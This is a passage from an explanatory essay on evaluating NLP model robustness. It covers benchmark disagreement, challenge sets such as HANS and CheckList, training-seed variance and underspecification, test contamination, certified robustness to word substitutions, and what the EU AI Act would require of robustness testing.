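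Benchmarks agreed slightly more when they shared a dataset than when they divided different datasets in the same way. The average τ was 0.38 between different divisions of one dataset and 0.32 between the same kind of division of different datasets. The gap is small, and the second average covers few pairs because the researchers didn't have every kind of division for every dataset. But an extra comparison also supports this. When the test items in all four datasets were longer than the training items, the average τ was 0.16, ranging from −0.09 for SCAN and GeoQuery to 0.54 for COGS and GeoQuery.

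Splits of the two human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, agreed much better (0.54 on average) than splits of the two program-generated datasets, SCAN and COGS (0.22). Human authorship may not be the reason for the difference. GeoQuery and Spider are also more alike as tasks, since both require models to turn questions into database queries. Most of the SCAN scores are also so low that the rankings mean little. On one SCAN split, five of the six approaches got less than 1% of the items right.

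The choice of words affected the rankings too. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the words in three datasets with random strings of letters, which lowered the scores of BART and T5 but not those of models without pretraining. On one division of SCAN, the rankings before and after the replacement correlated at only τ = 0.23 to 0.29, although the rules of the task hadn't changed. They attribute this to an unfair advantage that pretraining had given BART and T5 on the original words. The random strings might also have caused these models trouble because pretraining accustoms a model to real words.

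Some of the best agreement was between a compositional test and an ordinary one. The random split of GeoQuery, whose training and test items come from the same distribution, had a τ of 0.84 with a compositional split of Spider. The obvious explanation is that T5 is better than most of the other models.

### Comparing methods against spurious correlations

Benchmarks can also rank training methods instead of models. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* examines benchmarks for methods meant to stop models from using spurious correlations. The method that did best on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, was second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

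The paper sets three requirements for a valid benchmark. A model trained in the ordinary way must be much less accurate on some groups of items than on others, and different methods must get different worst-group accuracies. The benchmark must also have convergent validity, which here means that it agrees with benchmarks that pose a similar problem and disagrees with those that pose a different one.

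To decide which benchmarks are similar, the researchers trained the same model twice. The first time they used ordinary training, and the second time they gave each item a weight of N/N_g, where N is the number of training items and N_g is the number in the item's group. An item from a group that makes up 1% of the data then counts 100 times. They defined

K = log [P(correct labels | weighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)]

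where both probabilities are for the test items in the worst group. A high K means that the correlation makes the task harder, because penalising its use helps a lot. The size of the values suggests that they are averages per item. In that case, and with natural logarithms, a K of 1 means that the weighted model typically gives the correct label about 2.7 times the probability that the ordinary one gives it.

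K depends on how easily a model can learn the misleading feature and on how often that feature appears with a label. For instance, adding noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds lowered K, although each kind of background still appeared with the same birds.

For each benchmark, the researchers then plotted its agreement with the others against the difference in K. If the benchmark is valid, agreement should fall as the difference grows. They score convergent validity by how steeply agreement falls. The table also gives the standard deviations, in percentage points, of accuracy across groups and of worst-group accuracy across methods.

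| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| ImageNetBG (images) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Waterbirds (images) | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |

MNLI, with groups based on negation words, meets the first two requirements but not the third. The researchers aim this criticism at people who use MNLI for a purpose it wasn't designed for, not at MNLI itself.

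MNLI's convergent validity score and CivilComments' better one are both less secure than they look, because they depend on comparing K between text and image benchmarks. Nearly all the other benchmarks in the study consist of images. The researchers calculated K with BERT for text and with ResNet, an image network, for pictures, and they acknowledge in a footnote that K can't be compared between the two. They therefore left CivilComments out of a later experiment because they had nothing suitable to compare it with. A fair test would need several text benchmarks, all with K calculated from the same language model.

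Waterbirds' high score may also be partly due to the choice of benchmarks. The researchers made one of them, Citybirds, as a near copy of Waterbirds with different backgrounds and the same K, so the two should agree almost by design.

### Passing one kind of test and failing another

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) asked which popular tests are still hard. They collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, and fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters.

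One study counted an OOD test as no longer hard if at least one model scored over 90% in distribution and no more than three points lower on the test. Fourteen combinations of training and test set met this standard, including training on MNLI and testing on SNLI, which had been hard for ESIM in 2017. But models trained on MNLI still did badly on a set of dialogue sentences, so even tests that differ from the training data only in their source of text can give opposite results.

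Many challenge sets remained hard. Among models with at least 85% accuracy in distribution, the best score was 66.0% on ANLI's first round and 49.6% on its third. The best score on the PAWS pairs from Quora was 50.9%, less than a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". But the best model got 97.9% on the single-word replacements by Glockner and colleagues, on which the leading systems had once done poorly.

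CheckList exposed weaknesses that ordinary accuracy didn't. All 19 models scored above 89% on Quora Question Pairs, but one averaged only 51% on the 53 CheckList tests for that task. Each model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of these tests, and on seven tests every model scored 60% or below. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement levelled off, and accuracy on some tests fell by 10 points from one size to the next.

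Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on the datasets' training items, on the contrast sets. Its consistency was much higher than the 2020 models' on four datasets, including IMDb and Quoref. On BoolQ and DROP, it scored better on the original items, but its consistency didn't improve by a similar amount. On every dataset except IMDb, its consistency was still low and well below its accuracy on the original items. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't raise its consistency on any dataset.

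These results show that passing one kind of test doesn't predict passing another, but they don't show that the tests rank models differently. PAWS could simply be harder than SNLI for every model. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about which tests would be hard for current models.

### Why the tests disagree

Chance explains some of the disagreement. In Sun and colleagues' study, even repeated runs on the same division had a correlation of only 0.76. Dividing the observed correlation by the average reliability, a standard correction for unreliable measurements, gives 0.22/0.76, or about 0.29. This correction is only approximate for Kendall's τ and doesn't account for the small sample of six models, but the result suggests that random variation between training runs isn't the main reason for the low agreement.

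Differences in models' general ability have the opposite effect, making benchmarks appear to agree. They probably account for much of the agreement among the 32 question answering benchmarks, and for the match between the ordinary test on GeoQuery and the compositional test on Spider. They could also reconcile those findings with the unstable partial correlations, since benchmarks may agree about which models are better overall but disagree about which are more robust than their ordinary accuracy would suggest. The partial correlations are too noisy to establish that disagreement.

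The format of the data may also matter. Štefánik and colleagues observe that SearchQA separates the parts of its passages with special markers and that Natural Questions has references inside its passages, both of which would be unfamiliar to a model trained on SQuAD. They hypothesize that a low score could reflect trouble with the format rather than the questions. Removing the markers and retesting the same ten models would be a simple way to check this.

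Faulty items may also cause benchmarks to disagree. Gupta and colleagues examined five programs that automatically alter a text to make a model answer wrongly, and that are meant to leave the right answer unchanged. According to GPT-4, whose error rate they estimated at 10% to 20%, three of the programs changed the right answer in about 40% of the altered MNLI items. A model that gives the new correct answer to such an item is marked wrong, so a ranking based on these items partly favors models that ignore changes in meaning.

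The remaining explanation is that the tests measure different things. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) distinguish disagreements about what a task is from disagreements about how to measure it. They asked 46 people who work on language technology to rate, from 1 to 6, how clearly and consistently the field defines eight tasks. NLI had the lowest average, 3.93, and machine translation the highest, 5.26. If people don't agree on what NLI involves, we have no reason to expect HANS, which is mostly about grammar, to rank models in the same order as ANLI, which often requires knowledge of the world.

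This explanation seems right for NLI, where the tests were never meant to be interchangeable. It works less well for compositional generalization, because agreement stayed low even among datasets that shared a definition. But such datasets may still test different skills. Longer commands in SCAN mostly require a model to keep track of repeated actions, while longer questions in Spider may involve more columns of a database. To separate the effect of the skill from that of the data, researchers would need to test each skill in several formats, on many models of similar ability.

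## What a passed test can and cannot certify

Suppose a model makes no errors on 300 items that an evaluator drew at random from some source. If its true error rate on that source were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, n items without an error give a bound of about 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 items without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.1%.

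The bound on a model's error rate applies only to items produced the same way as the test items. GPT-4's perfect score on the non-entailed lexical overlap items in HANS gives a bound of about 0.2%, if half of the 3,000 items for that heuristic were non-entailed. That bound covers only sentences from five templates, so it doesn't conflict with GPT-4's many errors on the subsequence items.

Most people who use HANS want to know how a model handles grammar in general. For that purpose, the sample is five constructions, however many sentences each template generates. Five successes in five tries only rule out a failure rate above about 45%, since 0.55^5 is about 0.05. Even that assumes the five are a random sample of constructions, but HANS includes them because the heuristic gives the wrong answer on them.

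For the same reason, a challenge set isn't a random sample of anything a user will send. A model's error rate in use is

E = Σ w_k e_k

where w_k is the share of inputs that are of kind k and e_k is the error rate on that kind. A challenge set estimates e_k for a few kinds and says nothing about w_k. If sentences with swapped nouns make up 1% of the inputs, a perfect score on them leaves the other 99% untested. A failure is easier to interpret. One wrong answer to a clear item proves that the model can make that error, however the evaluator found the item.

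A right answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined how recent language models solve hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model estimated the size of the primes and tried nearby numbers until the product matched. The paper counts this as a shortcut because the problem calls for number theory. An automated judge attributed between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers to shortcuts, depending on the model. The judge caught only about 61% of the shortcuts that human experts identified, so the true shares may be higher. But the search is good enough for someone who only needs the answer, because multiplying the six primes proves that they are right.

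### One trained model, not its recipe

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the items.

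They were also fairly consistent on five of the six groups of HANS items. On the sixth, the non-entailed lexical overlap items, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table shows the percentages for the five constructions in that group.

| Construction | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
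| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The four scores for ordinary BERT in the previous sections range from 9.5% to 38.9%. All of them lie between 5% and 55%, so chance in training could explain the differences between those papers. A researcher who trained BERT only once could have concluded either that it usually detects swapped nouns or that it never does.

Random variation in the test items can't explain this spread. With 1,000 items per construction, that variation would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points on the swapped sentences, but the actual figure was 17. The models also differ in a way that researchers can detect without HANS. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the models that did relatively well on the overlap items lie in a separate "basin"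 from those that failed. Roughly, gradually changing one model's weights into another's keeps the training loss low if both models are in the same group, but raises it if they are in different groups.

On smaller tests, much of the variation in scores between training runs can be luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of test items. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's variation therefore came from the particular test items, while the larger model's runs differed in quality.

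A few runs aren't enough to measure a training method when results vary as much as they do on HANS. BERT's scores on the overlap items had a standard deviation of 12 points, so an average over five runs has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. Reducing that to five points takes about 25 runs. Scores on ordinary tests can also vary between runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 in accuracy on RTE across five random seeds, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

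OOD scores can change within a single fine-tuning run. Boglioni and colleagues found that OPT's scores rose and fell widely and unpredictably, though OLMo2's didn't. A pass may therefore apply only to the particular checkpoint that was saved.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out accuracy. When those models behave differently on other data, a researcher can't tell from the held-out test which one is better, and random details of training determine which one they get.

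Underspecification differs from the usual explanation of shortcuts, in which using the shortcut raises in-distribution accuracy. If the most accurate model has to use a shortcut, retraining should reproduce the fault every time. When training is underspecified, some equally accurate models have the fault and others don't, so a model can avoid it without losing in-distribution accuracy.

BERT's results fit the second description for swapped sentences but not for passives, because all 100 models failed on passives. That failure is evidence about the recipe, and missing grammatical knowledge could explain it, as the retraining experiments with swapped sentences suggested.

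D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining. They pretrained the large version of BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version on MNLI 20 times. Accuracy on matched MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Accuracy on HANS and most of Naik and colleagues' stress tests varied much more, and both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds affected it.

These models' MNLI scores would be little help in choosing the best one on HANS, since the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.07. HANS scores were also nearly unrelated to stress test scores, with correlations between −0.1 and 0.2, so a developer who trained 100 models and kept the one with the best HANS score would gain little on negation or spelling errors. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes an individual saved model, and that comparing architectures or training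 methods requires several random seeds.

### After a test is published

Once a test is public, developers can use it to choose among models, which weakens the sampling bound. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 models on the same 300 items, and each has a true error rate of 1%. Each model has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.951^20, or about 63%.

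The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% by the number of models. With 20 models, the bound rises from about 1% to 2%, and with 1,000 models to about 3.3%. The correction is modest, and it is unnecessary if the evaluator draws fresh items from the same source.

New test items don't help when developers have tuned a model to the kind of sentence a test uses. If they keep every training method that raises HANS scores, the final model may be good at HANS sentences, including new ones. But its HANS score is then weaker evidence of how it handles other kinds of sentence, because the developers chose its training methods by that score.

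Training on the test's templates has a similar effect. In the retraining experiments, BERT's success on HANS after such training didn't extend to entailed passives left out of the training data. A developer might include items built from the templates deliberately, or collect them by accident with other text from the web.

A search of published training data can find exact copies of test items, but not paraphrases or new sentences from the same template. If the data isn't available, researchers can have a model complete a test item or fill in a missing word, or they can measure the probability it assigns to the text. A model can do well on these checks without having seen the item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that a model correctly guessed 43–70% of the missing words in sentence pairs, but only 23–35% when the word didn't also occur elsewhere in the item. Boglioni and colleagues tried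 two such checks on OPT and OLMo2 and got mostly inconclusive results.

Finding a test item in the training data doesn't prove that the overlap raised the model's score, so researchers have to compare its scores on seen items and equally difficult unseen ones.

### "Out of distribution" without known training data

Even when only the developer knows what a model was trained on, evaluators can make narrower claims. If they write the test items after training ends, those items can't have been in the training data, though shortcuts the model learned from that data may still work on them.

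An evaluator can also describe how two tests differ, instead of how a test differs from the training data. Other people can check the claim "Accuracy fell by ten points when we swapped the nouns" without knowing what the model was trained on, but they would need to know that to check the claim "The model generalises out of distribution".

### Proving that no substitution changes a prediction

Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs tried, a formal certificate can cover a whole set of inputs at once. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, consider an attacker who can replace any number of words in a text with similar ones. Each word has at most eight substitutes, its nearest neighbours in a word-vector space that keeps antonyms apart. The median IMDb review has about 10^31 permitted versions, far too many to test one by one.

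Their method, interval bound propagation, works in three steps:

1. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number, the method finds the lowest and highest value among the word and its substitutes.
2. It uses these ranges to calculate the lowest and highest possible output of the first layer, then does the same for each later layer.
3. If even the worst possible final score gives the right label, no combination of substitutions can change the prediction.

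For a layer that calculates a weighted sum, z = Σ a_j x_j + b, where each x_j lies between l_j and u_j, the range of z is μ ± r, with

μ = Σ a_j (l_j + u_j)/2 + b

r = Σ |a_j| (u_j − l_j)/2

For example, a classifier might call a two-word review positive if 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is above zero, where x₁ and x₂ represent the words. If substitutions can move x₁ between 0.6 and 0.9 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.2, the range of possible scores has midpoint μ = 1.05 and radius r = 0.45. The lowest possible score is 0.60, so the classifier still calls the review positive under any of these substitutions.

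The method can also fail to certify a safe prediction, because it ignores how values depend on one another. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but subtracting the two ranges gives −1 to 1. These errors can build up from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to reduce the worst-case bound as well as the ordinary loss. The table gives the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDb reviews.

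| Training | Accuracy when a program searches for harmful substitutions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the worst-case bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that a network gets right in every permitted version lies between the figures in the two columns. The search figure can be too high because the search may miss a harmful combination, while loose bounds can make the certified figure too low. The two figures differ by less than a point for the network trained with the bound.

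That network's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. Across the networks tested, each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. Checking certificates for 1,000 reviews took only five seconds, though, compared with over three hours for the search.

The certificates cover only word substitutions, not added, deleted or reordered words. Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% of the SNLI test items for the Decomposable Attention model, even though that model ignores word order and so must give the same answer to "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor".

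A certificate also depends on which words are listed as substitutes. If a listed word changes the right answer, the certificate guarantees an error. Neighbours of neighbours can't all count as substitutes, because Jia and colleagues found that linking words this way would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in a single group, including both "good" and "terrible".

### How far certification reaches

A parallel paper, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), applied the same technique to character changes as well as synonym substitutions. The technique is harder to apply to larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that it gave no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

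Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, calculate tighter bounds for transformers, the type of network that includes BERT. Their largest standard model has six layers, and they also tested TinyBERT, a compact model with four. In each task, they looked for the largest distance that a single word's vector could provably move without changing the prediction. On six-layer models, their method certified distances up to about 3.6 times as large as an earlier method. It averaged 974 seconds per task on film reviews, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier one. They acknowledge that a larger certified distance may mean little in practice, because the region around a word's vector may contain few actual words.

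Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how sharply the output of two older types of network, convolutional and recurrent, can change. They claim to improve "certified robust accuracy" by up to 23.4%, but their results table gives accuracy against three attack programs, which is not a certificate. The highest figure for questions from Yahoo! Answers, 90.7%, covers only items that the network got right before the attack. The network's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, so it was right both before and after the attack on about 57% of all items.

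Randomised smoothing can be used on larger models because it doesn't require analysing the network's internal calculations. The evaluator makes many randomly altered copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the statistics of the model's answers. *CluCERT* (2025) applies a version of this to ChatGPT-3.5, with 1,000 altered copies of each input. The guarantee is statistical and applies to the whole procedure of altering the input and combining the answers, so a user who sends the model a single prompt doesn't get the same protection.

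### What a legal requirement would have to specify

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers robustness in a broader sense. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, these systems, including those that screen job applicants, will have to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article itself sets no error rate and names no benchmark, though under it the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

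To check such a requirement by testing, a regulator would have to decide which inputs count, how many errors are acceptable and how much confidence is enough. A test of a system that screens applicants should include a random sample of real applications. An average error rate could hide errors that affect one group of applicants. Showing that the error rate is below 1% in each of ten groups would take about 3,000 items in total, with no errors on any of them.

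The result would apply to one version of the system, so the provider would need to test it again after retraining. The provider would also need new samples over time, because the applications may change even if the system doesn't. Challenge sets could help a regulator look for particular faults, but a good score on HANS wouldn't show that a screening system meets the requirement.

### Claims that a pass supports

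No test described here justifies the unqualified statement that a model is robust. An evaluator could defend claims such as these, of which the second and last use results reported above and the others are invented examples:

- **Random sample:** "This version made no errors on 300 questions that we drew at random from those users sent in May. With 95% confidence, its error rate on that month's questions is below about 1%."
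- **Challenge set:** "GPT-4 got all the non-entailed lexical overlap items in HANS right, and 96.7% of the entailed ones. On these templates, it doesn't answer 'entailment' just because the words match. This result doesn't cover other constructions."
- **Training method:** "We trained 25 models with different random seeds, and all of them scored above 90% on this test. With 95% confidence, at least 88% of models trained this way would do the same."
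- **Unknown training data:** "We wrote these items after the developer had finished training the model, so it can't have seen them. We don't know how closely they resemble its training data."
- **Formal certificate:** "For 742 of these 1,000 reviews, the network gives the right answer under every combination of the listed substitutions. The proof doesn't cover added, deleted or reordered words."
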